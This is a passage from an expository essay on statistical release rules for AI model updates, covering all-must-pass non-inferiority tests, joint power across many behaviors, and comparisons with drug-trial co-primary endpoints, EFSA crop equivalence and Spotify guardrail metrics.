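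Other proposals give up the 5% ceiling. *Method of balanced adjustment in testing co-primary endpoints* describes a 2007 proposal by Christy Chuang-Stein and colleagues for trials with several co-primary endpoints, which raises the level of each test until the average false-positive rate, rather than the worst one, reaches the limit. A simple version for two independent behaviors averages over two harmful candidates. The first is at the margin on both behaviors, and the second is at the margin on one behavior and unchanged on the other. The average stays at 5% if each test runs at about 9.7%, which moves the cutoff from 0.84 to 1.08 points.

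These are the decisions each rule would make in the running example, for different pairs of estimated regressions:

| Estimated regressions (points) | All must pass | Test I | Test II | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | Release | Release | Release | Release |
| 0.5 and 1.0 | Block | Block | Block | Release |
| 1.0 and 1.0 | Block | Release | Release | Release |
| 1.0 and 1.95 | Block | Block | Block | Block |
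| 1.95 and 1.95 | Block | Release | Release | Block |
| 3.0 and 3.0 | Block | Block | Release | Block |

Test I releases a candidate that looks 1 point worse on both behaviors but blocks one that looks 1 point worse on the first and only half a point worse on the second, so a better result can turn a release into a rejection. With a margin of 2 points, Test II even releases a candidate that looks 3 points worse on both. Berger called this property counterintuitive and thought Test II might be mainly of theoretical interest.

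Perlman and Wu (1999), in *The Emperor's New Tests*, object to the whole approach. They argue that a test should measure how strongly the data favor one hypothesis over the other, and that two estimates at the margin can't be strong evidence that both behaviors are inside it. They also point out that Berger's tests gain power by passing more candidates of every kind, including harmful ones. The tests stay within the 5% limit only because the highest chance of a false release doesn't increase. For a candidate at the margin on both behaviors, Test I raises that chance from 0.25% to 2.5%.

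Berger and Hsu had defended such tests in their bioequivalence paper, writing that "notions of size, power, and unbiasedness are more fundamental than 'intuition.'" Perlman and Wu replied that this attitude puts the credibility of statistics at risk. Their strongest example comes from bioequivalence, where some of the sharper tests can declare two drugs equivalent however noisy the data are. Donald Schuirmann, commenting on Berger and Hsu's paper, called that property unacceptable. The no-detected-harm rule has a similar fault, because it gets easier to pass as the evidence gets weaker.

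Perlman and Wu concede that Berger's tests might make sense for someone with unusual prior beliefs, such as near-certainty that no candidate is close to the margin on both behaviors. But few developers could justify that belief. Still, a release rule is partly a commitment about error rates, so Berger and Hsu have some reason to emphasize them. A developer who cared only about the 5% ceiling could use Test I without breaking that commitment.

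I think the practical case against it is stronger than the philosophical one, because the gain is tiny.

For an update that changes neither of two behaviors, Test I raises the chance of release from 77.7% to 78.2%. With 30 behaviors, all 30 scores would have to land in the same lower band for Test I to help, which practically never happens.

A rule is monotone if a better result on some behavior never turns a release into a rejection. Lehmann showed in 1952 that the all-must-pass rule is the most powerful monotone rule at its level, under conditions that hold, for example, when the estimates are independent. Any rule that releases more good candidates at the same level must therefore sometimes reject a candidate that it would have released with a worse result. Decades later, Lehmann wrote to Perlman and Wu that he preferred the all-must-pass rule for this problem, and that he believed Jerzy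 Neyman, a founder of the theory behind the more powerful tests, would have too.

The average-error rule is monotone and releases noticeably more good candidates, but it lacks the worst-case guarantee. In the two-behavior example, a candidate at the margin on sycophancy and far better on accuracy would pass 9.7% of the time. Averaging makes sense if such candidates are rare, but they may be fairly common among model updates, since developers train on some behaviors and can damage others by accident.

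The FDA generally does not accept a relaxed significance level for co-primary endpoints, such as 6% or 7%, because it would weaken the assurance that the drug has an effect on each outcome it must improve. The same reasoning applies to a developer who has said that every behavior matters. If a somewhat larger regression on one behavior would be tolerable, the developer can widen the margin for that behavior instead of relaxing the level.

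### Limits of the guarantee

The guarantee covers one joint statement, that all 30 regressions are smaller than the margin. As Zhang and colleagues point out, it does not make 30 confidence intervals hold at the same time. Each behavior's upper confidence bound, the estimate plus 1.16 points in the running example, is correct 95% of the time. If the estimates are independent, all 30 bounds are correct only 0.95³⁰, or about 21%, of the time. So after a release the developer can state that every regression is below 2 points, but not that all 30 are below their own, often lower, bounds. To publish 30 bounds that hold together, the developer would need a correction such as Bonferroni's, which raises each bound by about 0.9 points.

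Suppose 27 behaviors pass and three fail. The developer keeps the incumbent but might still report that the candidate is safe on the 27 that passed. That report makes 27 claims, and any of them could be a lucky pass. If a candidate were exactly at the margin on all 30 behaviors, at least one would pass by luck about 79% of the time. Reporting which behaviors passed therefore requires a multiple-testing correction, even though the release decision doesn't.

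The 5% is the chance that a harmful candidate gets released, not the chance that a released model is harmful, which can be much higher. Suppose half of a developer's candidates are harmful, and the test passes 5% of those and only 20% of the harmless ones. Out of 100 candidates, the developer would release 2.5 harmful ones and 10 harmless ones on average, so one release in five would be harmful. That share depends on how good the candidates are and how often the test passes harmless ones, and the proof doesn't limit either one.

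The proof covers only the behaviors and kinds of prompts that the developer tests. It also assumes that the developer chose the candidate before seeing its test results, since trying several candidates on the same prompts makes it more likely that one passes by luck.

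## How fast does the chance of passing fall as behaviors are added?

In the running example, an update that changes nothing passes each test 88% of the time but passes all 30 only about 2% of the time.

### The arithmetic of passing every test

*Joint power* is the probability that an acceptable candidate passes every test. If the estimates are independent, it is the product of the pass rates for the single tests:

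0.88 × 0.88 × … × 0.88 = 0.88³⁰ ≈ 0.02

On average, an unchanged candidate fails three or four of the 30 tests, and the developer releases it only if it fails none. The odds are better for a candidate that has truly improved. This is the joint power with 2,000 prompts per behavior, for candidates with the same true change on every behavior:

| True change on every behavior | 1 behavior | 5 | 10 | 30 | 100 |
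|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point better | 99.5% | 98% | 95% | 87% | 62% |
| 0.5 points better | 97% | 86% | 74% | 41% | 5% |
| No change | 88% | 53% | 28% | 2% | <0.01% |
| 0.5 points worse | 68% | 15% | 2% | <0.01% | <0.01% |

With this much data and 30 behaviors, a candidate has to be about a point better on every behavior to pass reliably, despite the 2-point margin.

Companies that test changes to their apps have the same problem. They commonly give each test 80% power. Schultzberg and colleagues point out that with ten independent guardrail metrics at that power, the chance of passing all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or less than 11%.

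The product formula needs independence, but even without it, a candidate can't pass all the tests more often than it passes the hardest one, so joint power can't exceed the smallest single-test power. If one behavior in the example had only 500 prompts, an unchanged candidate would pass that test 41% of the time. Joint power would then be at most 41%, even with a million prompts for each of the other 29.

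The floor comes from adding up the miss rates, which are the chances that an acceptable candidate fails each test. The chance of failing at least one test is never larger than the sum of these chances, so:

1 − (sum of the miss rates) ≤ joint power ≤ smallest single-test power

For five behaviors with a miss rate of 12% each, joint power is between 40% and 88%, compared with 53% under independence. For 30 behaviors, the miss rates add up to more than 100%, so the lower bound is below zero and useless.

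### Designing each test for a lower miss rate

A developer can work backward from the floor by choosing an acceptable overall miss rate, β, and dividing it equally among the tests for the K behaviors. If each test misses an acceptable candidate at most β/K of the time, the miss rates add up to at most β, so joint power is at least 1 − β, however the estimates are related.

This is the Bonferroni correction applied to misses instead of false positives. It is needed because a candidate has many chances to fail. Schultzberg and colleagues prove this for Spotify's rule and say that, as far as they know, nobody had discussed it in the literature on online experiments. The success metrics together count as one more test, so with ten guardrails and an overall miss rate of 20%, they would design every test for a miss rate of 20% / 11, or 1.8%.

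For 80% joint power on 30 behaviors, each test can miss an unchanged candidate only 20% / 30 = 0.67% of the time. On the bell curve, that puts the cutoff for passing 2.47 standard errors above zero. The cutoff also has to be 1.645 standard errors below the margin, to keep the 5% level. The 2-point margin therefore has to span 2.47 + 1.645 = 4.12 standard errors, and since the models disagree on 10% of the prompts, the number of prompts per behavior is:

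n = 0.10 × (4.12 / 0.02)² ≈ 4,240

That is a little more than twice the original 2,000. If the 30 estimates are independent, the joint power is 82%, and about 4,170 prompts per behavior would be enough for 80%. The other 70 or so make it unnecessary to know how the estimates are related.

The same formula gives the prompts needed for other numbers of behaviors:

| Behaviors | Miss rate allowed per test | Prompts per behavior | Prompts in total |
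|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1,550 | 1,550 |
| 10 | 2% | 3,420 | 34,200 |
| 30 | 0.67% | 4,240 | 127,000 |
| 100 | 0.2% | 5,110 | 511,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.02% | 6,720 | 6.7 million |

Each tenfold increase in the number of behaviors, K, adds 1,600 to 1,900 to the prompts required per behavior, so the requirement grows roughly with the logarithm of K. It grows this slowly because the tail of the bell curve thins out very quickly. A modest increase in prompts moves the cutoff from 2.05 to 2.88 standard errors above zero, which reduces the miss rate from 2% to 0.2%.

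The total number of prompts grows faster than the number per behavior, because every behavior needs its own prompts. Adding a 31st behavior to the example would take about 5,000 more prompts, with 4,270 for the new behavior and 24 for each of the other 30.

Zhang and colleagues derive a similar formula from Hoeffding's inequality instead of the bell curve. If W is the width of the range of the per-prompt differences and γ is the distance between the candidate's true change and the margin, this many prompts per behavior are enough:

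n ≥ (W² / 2γ²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(K/β))²

This formula also depends on K only through a logarithm, but it requires far more data. In the example, the differences range from −1 to +1, so W is 2, and γ is 0.02 for an unchanged candidate. The formula then gives about 79,000 prompts per behavior instead of 4,240.

### Safe updates in simulation

Zhang and colleagues also simulated how often their rules release a safe update. The candidate was truly 1 point better on every slice, with a margin of 2 points. These are the shares of 20,000 trials in which it passed the exact intersection-union test:

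| Prompts per slice | 1 slice | 8 slices | 32 slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 48% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 512 | 96% | 69% | 24% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The product formula fits the middle row well. With 512 prompts, the exact pass rate per slice is 95.6%, and raising it to the 8th and 32nd powers gives 70% for 8 slices and 24% for 32. With four times as many prompts, the candidate almost never fails any given slice, so the number of slices hardly matters.

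The candidate in this simulation was an easy case because it had improved on every slice. With 512 prompts, a candidate with no change would pass each slice about 72% of the time and all 32 slices about once in 40,000 attempts.

With an unneeded Bonferroni correction to the 5% level, the improved candidate passed 16% of the time on 8 slices and never on 32, at 512 prompts per slice. At 2,048 prompts per slice, the correction barely lowered the pass rate.

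### When the results rise and fall together

Zhang and colleagues also tried the safe update in their 32-slice trials with shared random variation, using 512 prompts per slice. It passed 24% of the time with no sharing, 63% when half the prompts shared their variation, and 96% when all of them did. With full sharing, every slice gave the same result, so the pass rate was the same as for a single slice.

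Positive correlation between the tests raises the chance of passing because failures tend to occur in the same evaluations. One failure is enough to block the release, so further failures in the same evaluation have no effect. When failures are concentrated in fewer evaluations, more evaluations have none.

The running example with 2,000 prompts shows how large the effect can be. If every pair of the 30 estimates has the same correlation, the joint power for an unchanged candidate is:

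| Correlation between estimates | Joint power |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2% |
| 0.2 | 15% |
| 0.5 | 37% |
| 0.8 | 62% |
| 1 | 88% |

The accuracy of the product formula depends on how correlated the chance errors in the estimates are. If the developer tests two behaviors on separate prompts, the errors are nearly independent and the formula is roughly right, even when the behaviors are closely related. The errors become correlated when the developer grades the same answers for several behaviors. This also saves a lot of computing, but it works only for behaviors that the same kind of prompt can bring out.

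Outcomes in drug trials are naturally correlated because they come from the same patients. Offen, Chuang-Stein and colleagues, in *Multiple Co-primary Endpoints*, call the loss of power from requiring success on every outcome "reverse multiplicity." They reported that vaccine trials often have ten or more co-primary endpoints, and that glaucoma trials have required nine, which are eye pressure readings at three times of day in three different weeks. If each of nine endpoints has 80% power, the joint power is 13% under independence. Offen and colleagues put it at 58% with a correlation of 0.8.

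They also published the factor by which a trial has to grow to keep its joint power at 80%, compared with a trial that has one endpoint. Each endpoint is tested at a one-sided level of 2.5%, and the drug has the same effect on all of them, relative to the noise:

| Correlation | 2 endpoints | 3 endpoints | 9 endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.31 | 1.49 | 1.96 |
| 0.2 | 1.29 | 1.46 | 1.91 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.39 | 1.74 |
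| 0.8 | 1.17 | 1.27 | 1.48 |

A trial that needs 100 patients per group for one endpoint needs 146 for three endpoints with a correlation of 0.2. Correlations between co-primary endpoints reportedly range from about 0.2 to 0.8. Even at 0.8, nine endpoints need about 50% more patients than one. Weak correlation helps a developer little, since the table shows that going from 0 to 0.2 reduces the sample by only 1% to 3%.

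Sozu, Sugimoto and Hamasaki (2011), in *Sample size determination in clinical trials with multiple co-primary endpoints*, argue for using the correlation between endpoints in planning, because trial designers who assume independence recruit more patients than they need. They put the possible saving at 8% to 16% for two or three endpoints. That matters a great deal for patients, but a developer who can easily generate more prompts has less reason to risk overestimating the correlation.

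If the drug affects one endpoint much less than the others, correlation hardly matters, because the other endpoints almost never fail. According to Sozu and colleagues' figures for two uncorrelated endpoints, a trial has to be 31% larger than for one endpoint when the effects are equal, but only 10% larger when one effect is 1.25 times the other. When one effect is twice the other, adding the second endpoint doesn't require a larger trial.

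Offen and colleagues' preferred solution was to require fewer endpoints. If two endpoints have a correlation above 0.9, for example, they probably measure the same thing, and a trial could use one or combine them. A developer can check behavior metrics for similar duplicates. Dropping one removes the need to run its prompt set, but the developer has to decide to drop it before seeing the candidate's results.

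### Which behaviors limit the panel

Since joint power can't exceed the smallest single-test power, a few difficult behaviors can determine the size of the whole evaluation. *Sample Size Estimation using a Latent Variable Model* (McMenamin, Barrett and colleagues, 2019) gives an example based on a lupus drug trial with four outcomes. Tested separately, the outcomes would need 365, 273, 99 and 39 patients per group for 80% power. A trial that required success on all four would need 403 per group, only 10% more than the hardest outcome alone.

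For an AI developer, a behavior is hard to pass if the two models often disagree on it, if its margin is tight, or if it has few prompts. These are the prompts needed per behavior for 80% joint power on 30 behaviors:

| Prompts on which the models disagree | Margin of 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8,490 | 2,120 | 940 |
| 10% | 16,970 | 4,240 | 1,890 |
| 20% | 33,940 | 8,490 | 3,770 |

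Doubling the disagreement rate doubles the number of prompts needed, while halving the margin quadruples it. The margin therefore has the largest effect of any setting and is the most tempting to adjust. With 2,000 prompts per behavior, widening the margin from 2 points to 3 would raise the joint power for an unchanged candidate from 2% to 87%. Increasing every test's level from 5% to 10% would instead raise joint power only to 15%, and would double the limit on the chance of a false release.

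Disagreement rates vary a lot in practice. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (*When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, 2026) compared language models with compressed versions of themselves on benchmarks with right and wrong answers. Running the same model twice changed whether an answer was right on 1.3% of the questions. Most of the versions that stored the model's numbers less precisely disagreed with the original on 3% to 13%, and a version with many of its weights removed disagreed on 21%. At the same margin, testing the version with 21% disagreement would take about seven times as many prompts as testing one with 3%. An update with new training may well change more answers than compression does.

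### Dividing a fixed budget

The table implies that a fixed number of prompts should be split among the behaviors in proportion to each behavior's disagreement rate divided by the square of its margin. An unchanged candidate then has the same chance of passing each test. The developer can estimate the disagreement rates from earlier updates.

For example, the developer might set a 1-point margin on five of the 30 behaviors, such as help with weapons, and keep 2 points for the other 25. The models still disagree on 10% of the prompts for each behavior. Under the proportional rule, each of the five gets 16,970 prompts and each of the others gets 4,240, for a total of about 191,000. The five behaviors with the 1-point margin get 44% of the prompts.

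If the estimates are independent, the joint power is 82%. Spreading the same 191,000 prompts evenly would give each behavior 6,360. An unchanged candidate would then pass each strict test only 81% of the time, and the joint power would fall to 35%.

Giving the easier tests slightly more than their proportional share of prompts would raise the joint power to about 85%, because those tests need fewer extra prompts to shrink the standard error by the same amount. The gain is small, and the proportional rule is easier to explain and to set in advance.

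### How much pairing saves

Reaching 80% joint power takes 4,240 prompts per behavior. Testing both models on the same prompts instead of separate sets reduces the number of answers each model has to generate by about 102,000 over the 30 behaviors.

If each model shows a behavior at rate r, two unrelated models would disagree on 2r(1 − r) of the prompts. The factor by which pairing reduces the variance is that figure divided by the actual disagreement rate. Kübler and colleagues give the example of two models that each answer about half the questions correctly and disagree on 10%. Unrelated models would disagree on 50%, so pairing reduces the variance fivefold. Zhang and colleagues constructed an example in which nearly all the noise was common to both models, and pairing reduced the variance about 200-fold. Wang found that the paired variance is usually near r(1 − r), which implies a factor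 of about two for typical pairs of models.

Prompts on which the models always agree make the test longer but add no information about the difference between the models. Kübler and colleagues tried to remove such prompts in advance. They ran one model ten times on a benchmark of 12,032 questions, with some randomness in its answers, and found 5,604 questions that it got right every time or wrong every time. Dropping these nearly halved the test, and the remaining questions still included 86% of the model's disagreements with one compressed version of itself and 89% of those with another.

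This is more dangerous for a release test than for a test that looks for harm. The missing 11% to 14% of disagreements were on questions that the screening had marked as stable, and new training could change many more of those answers than compression did. An update could then regress on prompts that the developer no longer checks. The developer can guard against this by keeping a random sample of the dropped prompts in the test and weighting them to represent the rest.

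The developer also has to keep the original number of prompts in the denominator. Otherwise a 2-point regression on the full set would measure as nearly 4 points on the trimmed one, and the same margin would correspond to a smaller regression on the full set.

### A test that no update could pass

Zhang and colleagues tried their procedure on real but very small models. They trained a neural network to recognize handwritten digits on a public collection of 1,797 images and treated each of the ten digits as a slice. The candidate could lose at most 3 points of accuracy on any digit. They set aside 360 images for the release test, 35 to 37 per digit, and repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

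In the first version of the experiment, the update trained the network further on only the digits 0 to 4. The network lost much of its accuracy on the other digits, and its overall accuracy fell from 95% to 73%. The researchers then searched for blends of the old and new weights that kept the old accuracy, and submitted the most promising one for release. In the second version, they continued training on all ten digits, which raised accuracy from 94.8% to 95.9%, and again submitted a blend. These blends averaged between 95.4% and 95.7%, so they also looked better than the incumbent. Every submission failed in both versions, so the incumbent stayed in service all ten times.

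The release test used Hoeffding's inequality, which gave an allowance for chance of 41 points with 36 images per digit. To pass, a candidate had to beat the incumbent by about 38 points on every digit. The incumbent was right more than 90% of the time, so even a perfect network would have failed. Zhang and colleagues calculate that reducing the allowance to 3 points would take about 6,658 images per digit. Even then, an unchanged candidate would pass each digit only about half the time. By their formula, an 80% chance of passing all ten digits would take about 30,600 images per digit.

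Much of that difficulty comes from the choice of test. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the scores, so it doesn't account for how rarely two similar networks disagree. If the networks disagreed on 5% of the images, the bell-curve formula would require about 760 images per digit. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their bound can be too cautious and that a test designed for paired results might do better. They kept their original test after seeing the failures, since switching at that point would have undermined the guarantee.

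Even a more powerful test would not have passed these updates. A candidate that is exactly 3 points worse on a digit, and never right where the incumbent is wrong, would still agree with the incumbent on all 36 images about 33% of the time, so perfect agreement on 36 images cannot rule out a 3-point regression at the 5% level. That would take perfect agreement on 99 images. Perfect agreement on 36 can rule out only regressions of more than about 8 points.

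## With enough behaviors, is some real regression bound to occur?

The power calculations so far assumed that an update changes every behavior by the same amount, but real updates make some behaviors better and others worse. With enough behaviors, most large updates will make at least one too much worse. Using more prompts can keep a good candidate from failing by chance, but it can't help a candidate with a real regression that large.

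### Three meanings of "something got worse"

A *measured regression* is an estimated difference above zero. With 30 behaviors, at least one measured regression is practically certain even if the candidate's true rates are all unchanged. Each estimate is above zero about half the time, and the chance that none of the 30 is above zero is less than 1 in 100 million. With 2,000 prompts per behavior, the worst of the 30 estimates shows a regression of 1.4 points on average. With 200,000 prompts per behavior, that average falls to about 0.14 points, which few developers would worry about.

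A *true regression* is a rise in a behavior's true rate, however small. New training will shift practically every rate a little. If each rate is as likely to rise as to fall, independently of the others, the chance that none of 30 rates rises is 0.5³⁰, or about one in a billion. More data makes these regressions easier to detect, so with enough prompts, a no-detected-harm rule would block almost every update.

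A *regression beyond the margin* is a true regression larger than the developer has decided to tolerate. A release is false only if it contains one. Collecting more data doesn't make these regressions rarer, but they aren't inevitable. Their probability depends on how far the update moves the model's behaviors.

### A simple model of true changes

Suppose the true changes on the 30 behaviors are independent draws from a bell curve centered on zero, with a standard deviation of 1 point. About two-thirds of the behaviors change by less than a point. Each has a 2.3% chance of regressing by more than the 2-point margin, so the chance that none of the 30 does is 0.977³⁰, or about 50%. For 100 behaviors, it is 10%. On average, the worst of 30 true changes is a regression of 2.0 points, and the worst of 100 is a regression of 2.5 points.

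The 1-point spread is an assumption, not a measurement. This table gives the chance that every behavior is truly within the margin, with one assumption changed at a time:

| True changes | 10 behaviors | 30 behaviors | 100 behaviors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of 1 point, average of zero | 79% | 50% | 10% |
| Spread of 0.5 points | >99.9% | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Spread of 1.5 points | 38% | 6% | <0.01% |
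| Spread of 2 points | 18% | 0.6% | <0.01% |
| Average improvement of 0.5 points | 94% | 83% | 54% |
| Average improvement of 1 point | 99% | 96% | 87% |
| Average regression of 0.5 points | 50% | 13% | 0.1% |
| Correlation of 0.5 between changes | 87% | 76% | 62% |

The spread of the true changes matters most. With 100 behaviors, an update is almost sure to be acceptable if it moves them by half a point, but almost never if it moves them by 2 points. Correlation between the true changes helps for the same reason as correlation between test results.

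The model treats all behaviors alike, but real updates probably affect them unevenly. An update may barely change most behaviors and change a few a lot. If one behavior in ten has a spread of 3 points and the rest have a spread of a third of a point, the overall spread is still 1 point, but the chance for 30 behaviors is 46% instead of 50%. The model also leaves out repairs. A developer who tracks a behavior during training can fix a regression before the release test, which shrinks the spread for that behavior.

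Test noise lowers the release rate further. The evaluation with 4,240 prompts per behavior releases an unchanged candidate 82% of the time. If true changes have a spread of 1 point, it releases only about 1% of candidates, even though half are acceptable. An acceptable candidate's worst behavior has typically regressed by about 1.7 points, which is too close to the margin to pass reliably. With 100,000 prompts per behavior, the developer would release 36% of candidates, and with a million, 46%. More data cannot raise the figure much above 50%, because the other half of the candidates really do regress beyond the margin on at least one behavior.

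A developer can estimate the spread from earlier updates. The variance of the estimated differences across behaviors is the variance of the true changes plus the variance due to noise. If the estimates from 2,000 prompts have a standard deviation of 1.22 points and a standard error of 0.71, the true changes have a spread of √(1.22² − 0.71²), or about 1 point. GPT-5.5's estimated changes ranged from 3.2 points better to 7.5 points worse on nine categories of difficult prompts. Some of that range is noise, but its spread was probably larger than 1 point.

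### How updates have moved behaviors

A *negative flip*, in research on compatibility between model versions, is a question that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) trained Meta's Llama 1 and its successor, Llama 2, on the same multiple-choice test of language understanding. Accuracy hardly changed, at 72.7% and 72.9%, but on 10.3% of the questions Llama 1 was right and Llama 2 was wrong. The reverse must therefore have been true on about 10.5%.

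Flips in opposite directions cancel out in an average, so they don't prove that any behavior metric got worse. They cause a regression when the losses are concentrated in one kind of prompt. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, looked for this in two pairs of small open models and asked each model the same 2,000 exam questions ten times. A question counted as changed only if its accuracy moved by more than the models' run-to-run variation would explain.

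From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, accuracy rose by 1.6 points, and the newer model did reliably better on 11% of the questions and reliably worse on 10%. From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, accuracy rose by 2.8 points, and the newer model did reliably better on 15% and reliably worse on 13%. In both pairs, gains outnumbered losses in three of the four subjects. Losses outnumbered gains in physics for Llama and in law for Qwen.

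Some of this movement is unsurprising, since a model can only get worse on a question it always gets right. Qwen also had no more losses than Cacioli got by randomly swapping the two versions' labels. But swapping labels turns losses into gains without removing any changes, so the comparison doesn't show that the losses were noise.

*Alteron* flagged regressions in 16 of 81 comparisons, about one in five, after text classifiers were retrained, compressed into smaller models or switched to less precise numbers. Retraining raised one classifier's accuracy from 46% to 73%. But on the 7,513 examples that both versions classified correctly, the share of answers that stayed the same when extra spaces were inserted fell from 69% to 45%. Chance can't explain a drop that large on so many examples, though some of the other flags may be noise. The classifiers were also much smaller than a chatbot.

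Larger models have moved in both directions too. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, ran fixed prompts on dozens of models released over four years. When a simulated user pushed for something unwise or false, the oldest third of 38 models gave in 43% of the time, compared with 23% for models released since mid-2025. Over the same years, models' answers became more alike. Asked to pick a word, 27 of 44 models answered "serendipity" at least once in four tries. Later releases of Claude, GPT, Qwen and Grok were mostly more conformist than earlier ones, although the latest flagships partly reversed the trend.

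One change is hard to classify as better or worse. Adding "right?" to a question made an early GPT model 4 points more likely to agree with the user and a later one 28 points less likely. This is an improvement to a developer who measures only flattery, but a large regression to one who wants the user's phrasing not to matter. Parikh's comparisons span several model generations, and newer models differ in size and training, so a single update may change these behaviors much less.

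Spotify rolls back 42% of its app experiments after guardrail metrics detect regressions, according to Rydberg (2026) in *42% of Spotify experiments get rolled back. That's the point*. Later, the same article applies the 42% to changes that "either didn't improve the target metric or degraded something else," which is a much broader group. Rydberg's *The Real ROI of Experimentation* (2026) and Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* both use the figure for regressions alone.

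The narrower reading fits the company's other numbers. Spotify's *Beyond Winning* reports that about 12% of experiments end in a win and 64% produce a usable result, which leaves room for 42% with a regression and 10% with a clear finding of no effect. That classification counts each restart of an experiment separately and defines a regression as a metric that gets significantly worse, so the 42% most likely covers true regressions of any size, not only those beyond a margin. Because the 42% is a share of all experiments, not only successful ones, it also doesn't support the statement in Spotify's *What is Multi-Metric Decision Making?* that nearly half of the changes that improve their target also do harm.

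Spotify also reports that effects in a mature product tend to be negative, since improvements are hard to find and any bug can make things worse. If updates to a mature chatbot behave similarly, the model's assumption that effects average zero is optimistic.

### How food regulators handle the same problem

Companies that want to sell a genetically modified (GM) crop in the European Union must compare it with conventional crops on dozens of compounds, such as vitamins, minerals and fatty acids. Plant varieties differ naturally, so a GM crop will always differ from a conventional one in some way.

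The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses these crops, adopted two tests for each compound. Its *Scientific Opinion on Statistical considerations for the safety evaluation of GMOs* (2010) describes a difference test, which compares the GM crop with a closely related non-GM plant, and an equivalence test, which checks whether the crop falls within the range of ordinary commercial varieties grown in the same fields. Almost nobody had set margins for these compounds in advance, so the equivalence test bases them on the variation among the commercial varieties.

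EFSA considered the intersection-union test but thought a company was "not likely" to be able to claim overall equivalence in a real study with many compounds and strict margins.

*A statistical assessment of differences and equivalences* (2011), which sets out the method in detail, includes a simulation that supports this. The simulation drew a GM crop's composition at random from the same distribution as the commercial varieties. The crop passed the strict equivalence test on a given compound only 76% to 77% of the time. If 60 compounds were independent, it would pass on all of them about once in 10 million attempts. Real compounds are correlated, which would improve the odds, but such a crop would still usually fail on at least one.

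EFSA therefore grades each compound as equivalent, probably equivalent, probably not equivalent or not equivalent, instead of passing or failing the crop. A compound gets one of the two worse grades if its estimate lies outside the limits, much as in a point-estimate rule. In the simulation, about 5% of the ordinary crop's compounds, or three out of 60, got one of those grades.

*Comparative safety assessment of genetically modified crops* (Kleter, van der Voet and colleagues, 2023) lists the results for 33 GM crops that EFSA assessed from 2017 to 2021. Twenty-eight had at least one compound with one of the two worse grades. About half of the 33 had three or fewer such compounds, and some had as many as 24. EFSA did not reject these crops automatically. Where a compound's level also differed significantly from that in the related non-GM plant, its experts considered whether the change could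 make the food toxic, allergenic or less nutritious. They often concluded that it raised no concern, given its size and the compound's known function.

The same list shows that true differences can be far more common than differences beyond the margin. For a maize that combined five modifications, 97 of 124 comparisons with the non-GM plant were statistically significant, but only one compound fell outside the range of commercial varieties.

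A developer could likewise set margins from ordinary variation, such as the differences among past releases. But such margins describe what has been normal, and *A statistical assessment of differences and equivalences* warns that its own limits are not true safety limits. The expert review is harder to copy. Slightly unusual levels of most compounds in maize are harmless, while a developer usually measures a behavior because it can do harm. EFSA also reviews other organizations' products, whereas a developer reviewing its own model has a reason to excuse the model's failures. EFSA criticized a 2005 study whose authors found non-equivalent levels of calcium, iron and several vitamins and still claimed that the crop was equivalent overall.

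### When nearly every update fails

In the model with a 1-point spread, the chance that an update is truly within every margin falls below 5% at about 130 behaviors. With more behaviors, the all-must-pass rule blocks nearly every such update, however many prompts the developer uses. A smaller update, with a spread of 0.5 points, still has a 97% chance of being within every margin on 1,000 behaviors, so the rule mainly blocks larger updates.

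To make 80% of candidates truly acceptable, the developer could cut the panel to nine behaviors or widen the margin, to 2.4 points for 30 behaviors or 2.8 points for 100. These increases are modest, but repeated failures are a poor reason to tolerate more harm. The developer could also change the rule, for example to allow a few failures. With 100 behaviors, an update would have an average of 2.3 regressions beyond the original margin.

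The argument for accepting the strictness is that these updates should be blocked. The developer chose the margins, and a candidate that fails despite plenty of data is probably near or past one of them. The developer also learns which behavior failed and can train the candidate again. Rydberg makes a similar point about Spotify, where a high rollback rate is a sign that the experiments are working.

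A strict rule also gives developers a reason to look for ways of updating that cause fewer regressions, which they have little reason to do if they release whatever looks better on average. The training method in *MUSCLE* pulls the new model toward the old one's answers wherever the new one is wrong. For the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, it cut negative flips by 40% and raised accuracy from 72.9% to 79.5%.

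The argument against the rule is that keeping the incumbent also has drawbacks. Suppose an update improves behaviors by 0.5 points on average, with a spread of 1 point. It makes about 69 of 100 behaviors better, yet 46% of such updates regress beyond the margin on at least one behavior, so the rule should block them. Worse formatting can block a release as easily as more help with weapons. Each new metric also lowers the chance of release, which gives developers a reason to measure fewer behaviors.

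If nearly every update fails, managers will also start to make exceptions, and the 5% limit on false releases doesn't cover those. *AgentX* (2026) describes AI agents that propose and test changes to a recommender system under rules that allow for exceptions. Severe deterioration blocks a change, and moderate deterioration sends it to a person for review. This avoids rejecting many good changes, but unless the developer writes down in advance what a reviewer may excuse, it brings back the judgment calls that the all-must-pass rule was supposed to remove.

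Much of this disagreement depends on how the developer chose the margins. If a 2-point regression on any of the 100 behaviors would do serious harm, the developer should repair the update, even if most candidates then need repairs. If the developer chose 2 points for all of them because it was a round number, a failure on one behavior is weak evidence that the update should be stopped.

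## Does it help to test the most important behaviors first?

A developer who cares more about whether a model helps with weapons than about its formatting could rank the 30 behaviors and test them in that order. If every behavior still has to pass, the ranking doesn't change which candidates the developer releases, but it affects how many prompts it takes to find a failure and what the developer can claim about a candidate that fails.

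### Testing in a fixed order

In *fixed-sequence testing*, the developer writes down the order of the behaviors before seeing any results, then runs the usual non-inferiority test on the first one at the 5% level. If it passes, the developer certifies it, claiming that its regression is smaller than the margin, and tests the next behavior at the same level. After the first failure, the developer stops and certifies none of the remaining behaviors, however good their results look.

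Certifying behaviors one by one normally requires a correction, but a fixed order removes that need. Suppose the candidate is truly too much worse on several behaviors, and the first of these in the order is sycophancy, in third place. The two behaviors before it are within their margins, so certifying them is not a mistake. The developer can make a false claim only if sycophancy passes, because a failure there ends the sequence:

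P(any false certificate) ≤ P(sycophancy passes) ≤ 0.05

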